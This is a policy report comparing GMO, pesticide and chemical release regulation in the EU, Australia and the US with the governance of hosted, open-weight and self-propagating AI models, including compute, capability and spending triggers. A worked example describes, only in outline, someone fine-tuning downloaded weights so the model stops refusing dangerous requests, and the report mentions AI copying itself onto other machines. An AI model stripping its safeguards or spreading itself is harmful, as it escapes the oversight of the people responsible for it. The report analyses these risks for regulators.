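# What the regulation of GMOs and chemicals offers the governance of AI releases

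## GMO and chemical regulation in outline, and why AI is compared to it

Genetically modified organisms (GMOs), pesticides and industrial chemicals each have their own body of law, most of it written since the 1970s. A GMO is a living thing whose genetic material someone has changed with laboratory techniques, and the relevant law defines which techniques count. All these products can spread beyond the place where they are first used. Pollen drifts, solvent seeps into groundwater and spray lands on neighbouring land, and a recall cannot retrieve what has already spread. Much of the law therefore concerns the period before release, when an authority can still refuse permission or attach conditions.

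Since about 2020, a few researchers, lawyers and policy analysts have asked what the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) could borrow from these laws. The comparison is most useful for AI models that anyone can download and for AI software that could copy itself from one computer to another.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

Regulators of all these products distinguish between hazard, exposure and risk, which people tend to blur in everyday speech. Hazard is a product's capacity to cause harm, however likely or unlikely anyone is to encounter the product. Exposure is how much of the product reaches people or the environment, by what route and for how long. Risk is the chance and severity of harm, given both the hazard and the exposure.

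A bottle of caustic drain cleaner is the same hazard in a locked cupboard as on the kitchen floor, because the liquid can burn skin just as badly in either place. In the cupboard, exposure is close to nothing, and so is the risk. On the floor beside a two-year-old, the risk is serious. A household can reduce the risk by buying a milder cleaner, which lowers the hazard, or by fitting a lock, which lowers the exposure. Regulators can reduce risk in the same two ways. But a lock only helps while the liquid is still in the bottle, and once somebody has poured it away, exposure depends on the sewer, the treatment works and the river.

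### The main regimes

The European Union's main law on GMOs outside the laboratory is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001). It applies to deliberate release, which means intentionally introducing a GMO into the environment without specific containment, whether for a field trial or for sale. Whoever plans a release must assess its risks to health and the environment, notify a national authority and wait for that authority's consent. The legislators' reason, given in the preamble, is that living organisms "may reproduce in the environment and cross national frontiers", and the effects may be irreversible. Separate rules cover contained use, which is work behind barriers that limit an organism's contact with people and the environment.

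Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 bans anyone from dealing with a GMO, indoors or out, without authorisation. One statutory officer, the Gene Technology Regulator, makes the decisions. According to *How we regulate genetically modified organisms (GMOs)*, a guide from the Regulator's office (OGTR), the Regulator cannot issue a licence without a written risk assessment and risk management plan. The public can look up approved GMOs in a central database.

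The United States instead regulated biotechnology under existing statutes. In 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which divides responsibility among three agencies. Roughly, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) covers risks to plants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covers pesticides and many microbes, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers food and medicines. This avoided the need for a new law but made the system less clear. In its 2017 update, the White House conceded that the system's complexity can make it hard for the public to understand how the agencies evaluate safety and for smaller firms to navigate the process.

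All three systems are changing. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted separate rules for plants made with newer gene-editing techniques. A plant with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once the authorities have verified it (The Brussels Times, *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*). The European Commission has also proposed a Biotech Act that would amend the 2001 directive for modified micro-organisms (Applied Microbiology International, *EU Directive on the Deliberate Release into the Environment*). Australia plans to tie its requirements more closely to the level of risk (National Gene Technology Scheme, *Proposed amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001*). In the United States, a federal court struck down the USDA's 2020 overhaul of its rules in December 2024, which brought the older rules back.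 The department then asked the public for alternatives, with a view to possible deregulation (Federal Register, 2026). The general trend is towards lighter review for products that resemble familiar ones. Anyone who proposes GMO law as a model for AI should therefore probably specify which version of the law they mean.

REACH, the EU regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals, requires companies that make or import a substance in large amounts to register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its risks. Dodds (2020), in *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, identifies its key principle as "no data no market", which makes companies responsible for collecting the data and demonstrating safety. In the US, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 requires a company to notify the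 EPA before it manufactures or imports a chemical that is new to the US market. The agency then reviews the chemical and may restrict or ban it.

Pesticides are regulated more strictly than most chemicals because they are designed to kill living things and are spread outdoors. In the United States, a company generally needs an EPA registration under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) before it can sell one. The EU approves the active ingredient centrally, and national authorities then authorise each product that contains it. Chemical law and GMO law overlap. The EPA regulates some biotechnology under TSCA and FIFRA, including plants engineered to make their own insecticide. American officials have therefore applied chemical statutes to living things for decades, which gives some encouragement to people who want to extend the same ideas to AI.

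### Weights, hosted models and agents

Each AI model discussed here consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively small program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, which takes enormous computing power for the largest models. The trained weights are stored in files that are easy to copy, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without asking its developer.

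A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers back, but they don't get the model's weights. The provider can filter requests, close an account, change the model quickly or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone may download, copy and modify them. For example, a user can train the model further to remove behaviors that the developer put in, such as refusing certain requests.

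Either sort of model can drive an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps. For example, an agent might search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Self-propagating AI would be an agent that could set up working copies of itself on other computers without human help at each step.

### Three kinds of release

To make the comparison, this report sorts AI releases by how far they can get from their maker. No statute sorts them this way, and the scheme does not come from a regulator or an earlier paper.

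A hosted model resembles a substance kept inside a plant, because it stays in one place and its operator can shut it off. Harm can still spread beyond the operator's control. If a fraudster uses a hosted model to write a thousand deceptive emails, switching the model off does not unsend them. But a single company still controls the source of the harm, and a regulator knows which company to contact.

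Open weights resemble a dispersed, long-lasting substance in their persistence (how long a released product remains present and active) and in how hard they are to recall. After publication, the developer has no list of who holds copies and cannot make them delete the files. The comparison is weaker in other respects. A chemical becomes diluted as it spreads, whereas every copy of a file is as potent as the original. A chemical also acts on whatever it touches, while a file does nothing until somebody chooses to run it. Most of the harm therefore depends on a person's decision, and the law might reach that person.

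Self-propagating AI resembles a living organism in that it can multiply after release. The amount of a chemical in the environment cannot exceed what people have made and released, but organisms breed, so releasing a few may matter as much as releasing thousands. If software installed itself on new machines, the number of copies would no longer depend on how many the developer shipped or how many people decided to download. The software would still need computers to run on, as an organism needs habitat.

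As with drain cleaner, exposure depends on who controls access. The provider controls access to a hosted model, while everyone who has a copy of an open-weight model controls access to that copy. Exposure to self-propagating AI can grow without anyone granting access. An AI can also move easily from one of these categories to another. A thief who copies a hosted model's weights and posts them online turns a contained model into a dispersed one in an afternoon, and someone who builds an agent on open weights may try to make it spread.

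### Who has made the comparison, and to what end

Dodds wrote about hazardous substances and AI in a 2020 blog post, which Dodds described as a thought experiment and not well researched. Dodds was mainly interested in getting companies to register systems such as facial recognition and to share test data, as makers of the same chemical do. Yusoff published a legal comparison in 2025, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry approached the subject from evolutionary biology in 2026.

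The treatment most directly aimed at policymakers came from RAND, the American policy research organisation. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, looked at nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, chiefly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from the way governments and researchers had handled them. He scored the four on characteristics that he took to matter most for governance:

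| Characteristic | Genetic engineering | Encryption | Nuclear technology | The internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poses risks to safety or security | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dual use, meaning both civilian and military | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard for newcomers to enter as developers | No | No | Yes | Less so as time passes |
| Has physical assets that somebody can control | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

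Much of the argument depends on the last row. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have concentrated on things that inspectors can find and count, such as fissile material and missiles, because secrets leak and cannot be made secret again. Genetic engineering nearly always involves cell cultures, patients or other physical entities, and strict laws already govern work with them. Encryption, by contrast, is mostly knowledge and software. The US government spent two decades using export controls to try to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, but the users it probably worried about most got it anyway. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any scheme that depends substantially on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

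He then matches the histories to possible futures. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and tied to physical assets that can be monitored, nuclear governance offers lessons. If the risks are minimal, the hands-off approach taken to the internet is enough. If AI is accessible and may still pose great risks, which is the case relevant to open weights, he thinks the genetic-engineering model might suit it.

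The table has no column for AI, but this accessible and risky kind would have the same four entries as encryption: substantial risks, dual use (which Vermeer says is true of AI in general), low barriers to entry, and an end product that is a set of files. Genetic engineering differs on two of the four rows, including the one on physical assets. Vermeer still prefers the genetic-engineering model because governing encryption went badly. He grants that governments can probably always find some physical asset to control, such as computing hardware, but he doubts that this will be enough if people can build dangerous models on general-purpose machines.

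His history of genetic engineering covers the voluntary pause on gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s, which ended with the Asilomar conference of 1975, and the later dispute over editing human embryos. It leaves out field trials, consents for release and monitoring of crops. He concludes from this history that trusted bodies such as the US National Academies can help researchers and companies agree on norms, but he warns that agreement may prove impossible on some questions about AI. His report is therefore decent evidence that biology is a sensible place to look for ideas about governing accessible, risky AI. It is little evidence for or against the release laws, because he did not examine them.

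### Drug regulation, the better-known rival

Most people who want a biological or medical model for AI regulation choose medicines instead. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024) describes the FDA as the model cited most often in arguments for stronger AI regulation. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky recalls the Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, in which a badly prepared medicine poisoned more than 100 Americans, many of them children. Congress responded the next year with a law that let the FDA review drugs before companies could market them. Companies have a strong incentive to pay for studies because they cannot sell a drug without satisfying the agency. The AI Now Institute adds that this pressure produced much of what is known about how drugs work, and that AI needs the same pressure because developers now have little reason to document their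 systems or prove that they are useful.

The institute is more cautious about copying the whole agency. It finds that the FDA's approach translates best to particular applications, where a reviewer can ask whether a product is safe and effective for a stated purpose. A general-purpose base model has no single purpose, and nobody can list all its possible harms in advance. The institute also notes that the FDA's power drops markedly once a drug is on the market. Javorsky, who favours the drug model, raises a related difficulty when she asks how anyone would recall bytes. She grants that AI which the public can freely tune and use would be nearly impossible to regulate, but replies that only a handful of companies can afford to build the most advanced systems. Her reply is fair about who can build such a model, but it doesn't address what happens after one of those companies publishes the weights.

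GMO and chemical law has more to offer than drug law on products that spread and persist after release. A pill goes to a particular patient, who has usually agreed to take it, and the body clears most drugs within days. There are exceptions, the worst of which is antibiotic resistance. Pesticides and modified crops ordinarily go into open air, soil or water, so their regulators assess spread and persistence from the beginning. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came close to this concern when he urged the US Senate to set up a licensing agency for AI. In testimony that the AI Now Institute reprints among the calls for an "FDA for AI", he suggested, as one example of a test before deployment, checking whether a model can replicate itself and escape "into the wild". GMO reviewers routinely ask a very similar question, which drug reviewers don't have to ask about a tablet.

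The drug model also offers little protection to bystanders. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the users of an AI system, meaning the organisations that buy it, from the people they use it on, who often have much less power. For example, an employer buys screening software, but the results affect job applicants. In medicine, the patient is roughly both customer and subject, so informed consent can provide much of the protection. It can do very little for someone who lives beside a sprayed field, or for someone whom a stranger defrauds with a downloaded voice-cloning model. The European Parliament and Council's 2001 directive also covers harm to people who are not customers. It requires an assessment of direct and indirect, immediate and delayed risks to human health and the environment, so a likely harm three farms away belongs in the dossier even if nobody there bought the seed.

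## Which products need approval: triggers based on method, traits or quantity

GMO and chemical laws each start with a rule, called a trigger, that decides which products need review. A process trigger depends on how a product is made, a product trigger on what the finished product is or does, and a quantity trigger on how much of it a company makes or sells. A badly chosen trigger can let risky products skip review, however good the risk assessment is.

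### Process triggers in Australia and the EU

Australia has one of the purest process triggers. Its Gene Technology Act defines gene technology as "any technique for the modification of genes or other genetic ...", and anything made with it is a GMO, subject to listed exclusions. The definition also covers organisms that inherited traits from a modified ancestor, as Yusoff explains in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*. The drafters kept it broad so that new techniques would not make it obsolete. Yusoff defends the design as preventive and predictable. A laboratory knows before it starts work that the law applies, and nobody has to guess which traits will turn out to be harmful.

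The EU's 2001 directive on deliberate release also has a process trigger, but it exempts mutagenesis, which means changing an organism's own DNA without inserting any from another species. For decades breeders did this by exposing plants to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants. Then gene editing let scientists make a mutation at a chosen spot. Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other associations argued in court that the exemption should not cover this newer method.

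In July 2018 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, largely agreed with them in case C-528/16. It held that all organisms made by mutagenesis are GMOs, but that the exemption covers only techniques with a long safety record. According to the court's press release, *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018), the judges thought that editing a plant's own genes could have the same effects as inserting a foreign one, and that the new techniques could produce modified varieties at a rate "out of all proportion" to the old ones.

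The ruling appalled many scientists. EU Law Analysis (2018), a legal blog, quotes Professor Jansson, who had grown a gene-edited cabbage and photographed it before and after the ruling: "It's still the same plant." He was right about the cabbage, but he didn't address the judges' point about rate. If a technique produces new varieties much faster, more of them will reach fields before anyone has experience with them, even if each is no more dangerous than a conventional plant.

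Enforcement was a more practical problem. Laboratories can usually detect a gene from another species, but they cannot tell an edited plant from a natural mutant if the DNA sequences are identical. Inspectors then have to rely on the breeder's records.

### The EU's new rules for edited plants

The EU has since changed its approach. The European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) regulates plants made by targeted mutagenesis or by cisgenesis, which inserts DNA that conventional breeding could also have brought in. Parliament passed it by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update*. The European Commission says the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain subject to the old GMO rules.

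Plants that meet the regulation's precise criteria for category 1 will count as conventional. With targeted mutagenesis, each change may replace or insert at most 20 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) or delete any number. A developer may make up to three such changes in any one protein-coding sequence and up to 20 for each set of chromosomes. Bread wheat has six sets, so its limit should be 120. Plants that fail the criteria fall into category 2 and stay under GMO law. Plants with genes from species they could not cross with also stay under GMO law, as do animals and microorganisms.

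The new rules are based only partly on the characteristics of the final plant, although the Brussels Times describes them as based on these and not on the process. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) notes that large seed companies had long wanted product-based rules. The limits measure how much DNA has changed, which is a poor guide to what the plant does, since a single altered letter can matter more than a long deletion. Tolerance to herbicides and production of a known insecticidal substance do exclude a plant from category 1, whatever the size of the edit. But a breeder who obtains herbicide tolerance by editing needs authorisation, while one who obtains it with radiation keeps the old exemption, even though the legislators accept in the preamble that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds whatever the breeding technique.

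### Canada's novel traits

Canada went much further towards a product trigger. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency reviews "plants with novel traits" before anyone releases them into the environment. A trait is novel, roughly, if it is new to the cultivated populations of that species in Canada and could affect the environment. The breeding method makes no difference, so companies that used chemical mutagenesis to make herbicide-tolerant canola and wheat had to go through review, just as those that used genetic engineering did.

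This avoids the puzzle of Jansson's cabbage but leaves developers less certain whether they need approval. An Australian laboratory can tell from its own methods, whereas a Canadian breeder has to judge whether a trait is new and might affect the environment, and the agency may disagree. The breeder also has to know what the plant does. That is seldom hard with herbicide tolerance, which the breeder selected on purpose, but knowing what an AI system does is much harder.

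### The American detour

In 1986 the US set out to regulate the products of biotechnology rather than the techniques. But the USDA had to work with statutes about plant pests, so whether it regulated an engineered plant depended largely on whether the developer had used a plant pest to make it, such as the soil bacterium that genetic engineers often use to carry genes into plant cells. In 2011 the department concluded that it had no authority under those rules over a Kentucky bluegrass engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate, because the developer had inserted the genes with a gene gun and used no DNA from pests. A weed regulator might want to review a lawn grass that resists weedkiller, but the trigger depended on a laboratory detail that had little to do with the risk.

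The SECURE rule, a 2020 overhaul, was meant to fix this. It exempted plants with certain simple changes that conventional breeding could produce and focused review on a plant's traits. A federal court struck down the rule in December 2024, which restored the plant-pest trigger. In May 2026, the USDA asked the public whether it should keep distinguishing engineered organisms from conventional ones (National Law Review, *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation*, 2026).

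The old trigger failed to cover the bluegrass, but it also makes the opposite mistake of covering products that seem unlikely to need regulation. Bergeson & Campbell's *APHIS Seeks Comments On Petitions To Deregulate Certain Products* (2026) lists a marigold engineered to have red petals among the products whose developers were seeking release from regulation in February 2026. The department had to prepare a draft risk assessment for the marigold, as it did for insect-killing maize.

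### Counting tonnes, and exempting what is already there

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, uses a quantity trigger. A company must register a substance once it makes or imports one tonne a year, and must provide more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. It can work out its tonnage band from its own records without knowing anything about the hazard.

REACH uses tonnage as a proxy for exposure, on the assumption that more of a substance reaches people and the environment when companies produce more of it. This assumption is rough, since a thousand tonnes kept in sealed reactors may reach fewer people than two tonnes in a spray cleaner. REACH partly allows for this by setting lighter requirements for intermediates that companies use up under strictly controlled conditions. Its separate authorisation procedure for the most worrying substances has no minimum tonnage. GMO law generally has no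 minimum quantity either, because organisms can multiply after release.

In the US, TSCA required advance review only for new chemicals. About 62,000 chemicals already in commerce could stay on the market without review, and the EPA had to build a case against each one it wanted to restrict. Before Congress rewrote the law in 2016 and ordered a systematic review of existing chemicals, the agency had restricted only five of them, or groups of them, under its main power to do so. The exemption also gave old chemicals an advantage over new ones that might have been safer.

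AI law faces the same choice about models already in use. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave general-purpose models already on the market until August 2027 to comply, rather than exempting them permanently. A deadline works for hosted models but less well for open weights, because a developer can write the missing documents in 2027 but can't change the copies people downloaded in 2024.

### The AI equivalents

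Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26. These thresholds work as process triggers. Like an Australian geneticist, a developer can tell before starting that the law will apply, and regulators can apply it before they understand what the model can do.

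A capability threshold is a product trigger. It might cover any model that gives a novice substantial help with building a biological weapon, however the developer trained it. Capability is also the underlying test in the EU AI Act, which defines systemic risk by the capabilities of the most advanced models. A large amount of training compute only creates a presumption that a model meets this test, and the provider can try to rebut it.

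User numbers and revenue work as quantity triggers. The EU AI Act also uses user numbers: when the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, it can consider the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

A regulator who wants an AI equivalent of tonnage should count users rather than measure compute. Tonnage is a proxy for exposure. Compute thresholds are also set at powers of ten, but compute is a proxy for capability, which belongs on the hazard side, and it is a poor guide to how many people will use a model or how they will use it. A company could train a very large model and keep it in-house, or train a modest one and install it on every phone in Europe.

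### One model and two descendants

A worked example shows how far the triggers can disagree. Suppose that a developer trains a large model with 500 billion weights on 50 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. A standard estimate for training is six operations per weight per token, which gives

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

The model is above both the European and the American lines.

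Now a second company pays for access to the large model, uses it to generate a trillion tokens of text, and trains a small model with 10 billion weights on that text, a method called distillation. Training the small model takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22, operations. Generating the text takes more, about 10^24 operations, at about two per token for each of the large model's weights. The preamble to the EU AI Act suggests that this generation counts towards the total. Even with it included, the total is about a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one.

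Finally, the developer of the large model publishes its weights. Someone downloads them and trains the copy on 100 million tokens of examples so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. This takes 3 × 10^20 operations, or two millionths of the computation used to train the original model.

| Release | Compute trigger | Capability trigger | User or revenue trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | Covered | Covered if tests find the ability | Covered once it has enough customers |
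| Small model trained on its outputs | Not covered | Covered if it has learned the ability and somebody tests for it | Depends on sales |
| Stranger's fine-tuned copy | Unclear | Covered if the original was, and perhaps more dangerous | Probably not covered, and nobody can count the copies |

The entry is "unclear" because the answer depends on whether the law counts the compute used to train the original model. California adds the compute from later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, so the modified copy still counts as a frontier model. But the duties fall on whoever trained such a model, and it would be a stretch to say that the stranger did. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. The stranger would have to use over 100,000 times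 as much compute to reach that threshold. This is sensible for the thousands of people who fine-tune models for harmless purposes, but it means the law does little to restrain the few who remove safeguards.

Australian gene law deals with ancestry more directly, because an organism that inherits a modified trait is itself a GMO. Similarly, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Such a rule might cover an expensive version of the small model, but probably not the one in the example. It would also be hard to enforce, because text from the large model can pass through several hands before anybody trains on it, whereas a seed carries its parents' DNA.

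### How compute thresholds age

A tonne of benzene is the same quantity today as when REACH began, but the significance of a given amount of compute changes over time. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford 10^26 operations, and a threshold meant for a few leading models starts to cover ordinary ones. At the same time, better training methods produce more capability from the same number of operations, so dangerous models can appear below the threshold.

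*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) illustrates this with California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill also had a training threshold of 10^26 operations, which most supporters defended as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. No research had shown that models above that threshold were especially likely to cause catastrophe. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI had released o1, which improved its answers by spending more computation on each question after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and was almost certainly below the threshold.

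Those models are now old, but the problem they exposed remains. A count of training operations leaves out whatever a system gains from thinking longer or from running alongside hundreds of copies of itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether the count should include failed training runs that engineers restart, and what happens if a model goes on learning after release. Developers near the threshold would have reason to prefer answers that keep them under it, much as a seed company might prefer a gene gun to avoid a rule triggered by another method.

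Lawmakers can let a regulator update the compute threshold, as the EU AI Act does. This helps when the threshold has become too broad, but it doesn't help much if compute no longer indicates how dangerous a model is, because then no threshold would be right.

Switching to a capability trigger would deal with the small model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan have two serious objections. The first is that experts still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and the worrying ones may emerge midway through training, when they are hardest to assess. The second is that developers would have a reason to run fewer tests, since finding a dangerous ability would bring them under the law. The comparison with Canada fails here because a canola breeder set out to create the herbicide tolerance, whereas a model's developer may not discover for months what the model can do.

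### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the trigger on the company's spending. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Generalist legislators can understand spending more easily than training methods, and the list of companies that can afford to spend that much changes more slowly than the list of leading models. A high threshold would also exempt start-ups.

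Their deeper reason is that they think leading AI developers resemble banks more than drug companies. American law often regulates financial firms as firms, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines one by one, because a maker's later actions don't usually make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. An AI developer might fail to guard a secret training method, or miss an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems, and no list of model properties would reveal either problem.

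This argument is persuasive for hosted models and for work inside the company, but much weaker for open weights. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's own contrast, open weights resemble the pill, because the developer's procedures no longer affect what the copies do after publication. Ball and Ramakrishnan could fairly answer that a law covering the developer would also cover its decision to publish, which is the decision that matters most. But the second company in the example need not spend anywhere near $1 billion, and the stranger spends almost nothing. If distillation keeps making capable models cheaper, more of the danger will come from people whom a spending threshold is designed to exclude.

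Lawmakers can combine triggers, as California did in SB 53. The law applies some duties to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and reserves heavier ones for developers whose annual revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise the possibility of using a model's properties to decide which companies the law covers and then regulating the whole company. Australian gene technology law already does something similar. An experiment with a single organism brings a laboratory under the law, and the conditions of approval can then cover the accreditation of its facilities.

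## Who must show that a product is safe, and who decides

Once a trigger brings a product under review, someone has to produce evidence about it and someone has to judge that evidence. The law also has to settle whether the company may start selling if the authority hasn't answered within a fixed time, or has to wait however long the answer takes.

Suppose a company invents an industrial solvent and expects to make 15 tonnes of it a year. It applies first in the EU and then in the US. Some years later, it engineers an alga that makes the same solvent in open ponds, which it wants to build in Australia.

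### REACH: the company writes the file

At 15 tonnes a year, the solvent falls into the 10-to-100-tonne range of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), the legal text of REACH. Under the "no data, no market" rule, the company needs a technical dossier with the solvent's identity, its uses, advice on handling it and the results of prescribed tests. *Article 14*, reproduced by REACHOnline, also requires a chemical safety report from 10 tonnes a year. In it, the company describes the solvent's hazards and, if they are serious enough, estimates exposure in each use and explains how users can control the risk.

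If other companies make the same solvent, they have to share test data and normally file together. A lead registrant submits the common dossier. According to Ireland's chemicals regulator, the HSA, the others still register individually, with their own tonnage and uses, and refer to the lead registrant's file where necessary. Sharing data saves money and reduces animal testing. Before running the longest animal studies, which are required for larger tonnages, a company must propose the test to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and wait for its decision.

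ECHA then checks that the file is complete, but doesn't judge the quality of its contents at this stage. If the company hears nothing for three weeks, it may start production. The solvent is therefore registered without any official having found it to be safe.

Sachs (2009), in *Jumping the Pond*, called REACH the first major chemical regime to move the burden of proof on safety from government to manufacturers. This is true of the duty to produce data and of the most worrying substances, which companies may not use after a set date without an authorisation that they have to justify. But the authorities still have to show that an ordinary registered chemical poses an unacceptable risk before they can restrict it. ClientEarth's *No data, no market* (2023) reports only 28 restrictions between January 2011 and March 2022, about 2.5 a year, when the EU had expected 11 a year. ClientEarth campaigns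 for a stricter law, but it takes these figures from the Commission's impact assessment.

### What ECHA found when it read the files

ECHA examines some dossiers closely after registration. According to the Food Packaging Forum, it checked 222 in 2017 and requested more data for 151 of them (68%), calling the data essential for demonstrating safe use. The Food Packaging Forum also reported another round in which ECHA requested more data for 211 of 286 dossiers (74%). The missing information mostly concerned harm to unborn children, damage to genes, effects on fertility and long-term harm to aquatic life. Several of these require long, expensive studies, which is probably why companies left the information out.

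These percentages don't apply to all REACH dossiers, since ECHA deliberately picked many on substances of potential concern. They are still bad, because the dossiers that mattered most for safety were usually incomplete, and a company can normally keep selling the substance while it answers ECHA's questions.

The position has improved since then. By the end of 2025, ECHA had checked more than 30% of the substances that companies registered before 2019 at 100 tonnes a year or more (ChemLinked's *ECHA updates REACH evaluation statistics in 2025*). In 2025 it received 241 replies to its data requests and judged 70% of them sufficient (Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025*, 2026). ECHA's latest five-yearly report on the law finds better dossiers, though many substances still await full evaluation (EU Transition Pathways' *Sectorial reports*). Late updates also remain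 a problem (SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP*, 2026). ClientEarth cites an earlier ECHA figure that companies update only about 10% of registrations each year, and an official estimate that perhaps 500 of some 26,000 registered substances are well understood.

In April 2026, the Commission abandoned its plan to revise all of REACH. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), it will change only the annexes. It could still use those changes to ask for more data on low-tonnage chemicals, but it appears to have dropped compulsory registration of polymers, which include most plastics.

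*No data, no market… really?*, a French study of how REACH works in practice, helps explain why such a strict rule has produced so many weak files. It argues that regulators and companies manage chemical risks together, through systematic compromise and a good deal of teaching. Companies have most of the information and resources, so the authorities need their cooperation to run the system. The study regards this as necessary, but says that it undermines the "no data, no market" principle. This seems plausible. An agency that refused every flawed file would have to take thousands of ordinary chemicals off the market, many of them harmless, and an agency that wants to avoid this has to negotiate.

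A country that copies the EU's system may lack the staff to run it. Britain kept its own version of REACH after leaving the EU, but it did not keep ECHA's staff. Its regulator completed compliance checks on 13 dossiers in 2025, six of which led to draft decisions (HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*).

### TSCA: the agency has to reach a finding

In the United States, the company sends the EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts making the solvent. It must include the safety data it already has, but it doesn't have to run new tests to file. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. EPA scientists mostly had to predict a chemical's effects from its structure and its resemblance to chemicals they knew.

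Until 2016, the company could go ahead if the EPA did nothing within the 90 days. The agency could require tests by making a rule, but it first had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that substantial quantities would reach people or the environment, so it needed data before it could demand more. Bergeson and Engler (2026), in *TSCA Chemical Safety*, count only 130 testing rules in more than 30 years. Sachs had this problem in mind when he praised REACH for rewarding knowledge rather than ignorance, since under the old TSCA a company that never tested its solvent had no bad results to disclose.

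Congress changed this in 2016. The EPA can now order tests directly, and it has to make a finding on every new chemical before production begins. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company may go ahead. If it finds an unreasonable risk, or doesn't have enough information to judge, it has to impose restrictions. It must also publish its reasons.

| | Before 2016 | After the change |
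|---|---|---|
| Decisions on new-chemical notices | More than 700 a year | About 185 a year (2017 to 2024) |
| Average review time | Not given | 512 days, against a legal limit of 180 |
| New chemicals that the EPA restricted in some way | About 24% | About 85% |

The figures come from Bergeson and Engler, lawyers and consultants for the chemical industry, and need careful interpretation. The number of decisions fell partly because companies now submit fewer notices. A higher share of restrictions may also be what Congress wanted. The 512 days are harder to defend, because a company can't plan a factory around a deadline that the agency misses by eleven months.

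Bergeson and Engler's account suggests that missing data explain at most part of the delays and restrictions. The amended law makes the EPA decide without making the company test in advance, but they say the EPA restricts even chemicals with full European data sets, unless the data show a low hazard. Congress also left "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" undefined, and individual assessors have had to work out what it means. Some companies now launch new chemicals in the EU first, although REACH requires expensive tests before sale. They apparently prefer a large, predictable cost to a long, uncertain wait.

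### Australia: the regulator writes the assessment

The company would need a licence for its alga in Australia, because open ponds don't contain it. Australia bans making, breeding, supplying or even possessing a GMO without authorisation. The company supplies information, but the Gene Technology Regulator writes the risk assessment and risk management plan. According to Yusoff, these plans are 40 to 80 pages long. They describe how the organism could cause harm and how to manage each risk, and they set the licence conditions.

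The Regulator must consult a technical committee of scientists and a lay member, and invites public comments on the draft plan. A separate ethics and community committee advises mainly on general questions, such as consent and privacy when a treatment modifies a patient. It had met only 18 times since 2008, so it evidently does not assess each licence. The Regulator publishes the final plan and the reasons for the decision.

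The Regulator never considers whether the alga would be useful or profitable. It grants the licence if the risks are manageable and refuses it if they aren't, even if nobody needs the solvent or the company promises cheap fuel. Yusoff sees this as precaution built into the procedure. It also protects the Regulator from lobbying about jobs and exports. The states can consider markets, and several banned GM crops for years to protect the image of their produce.

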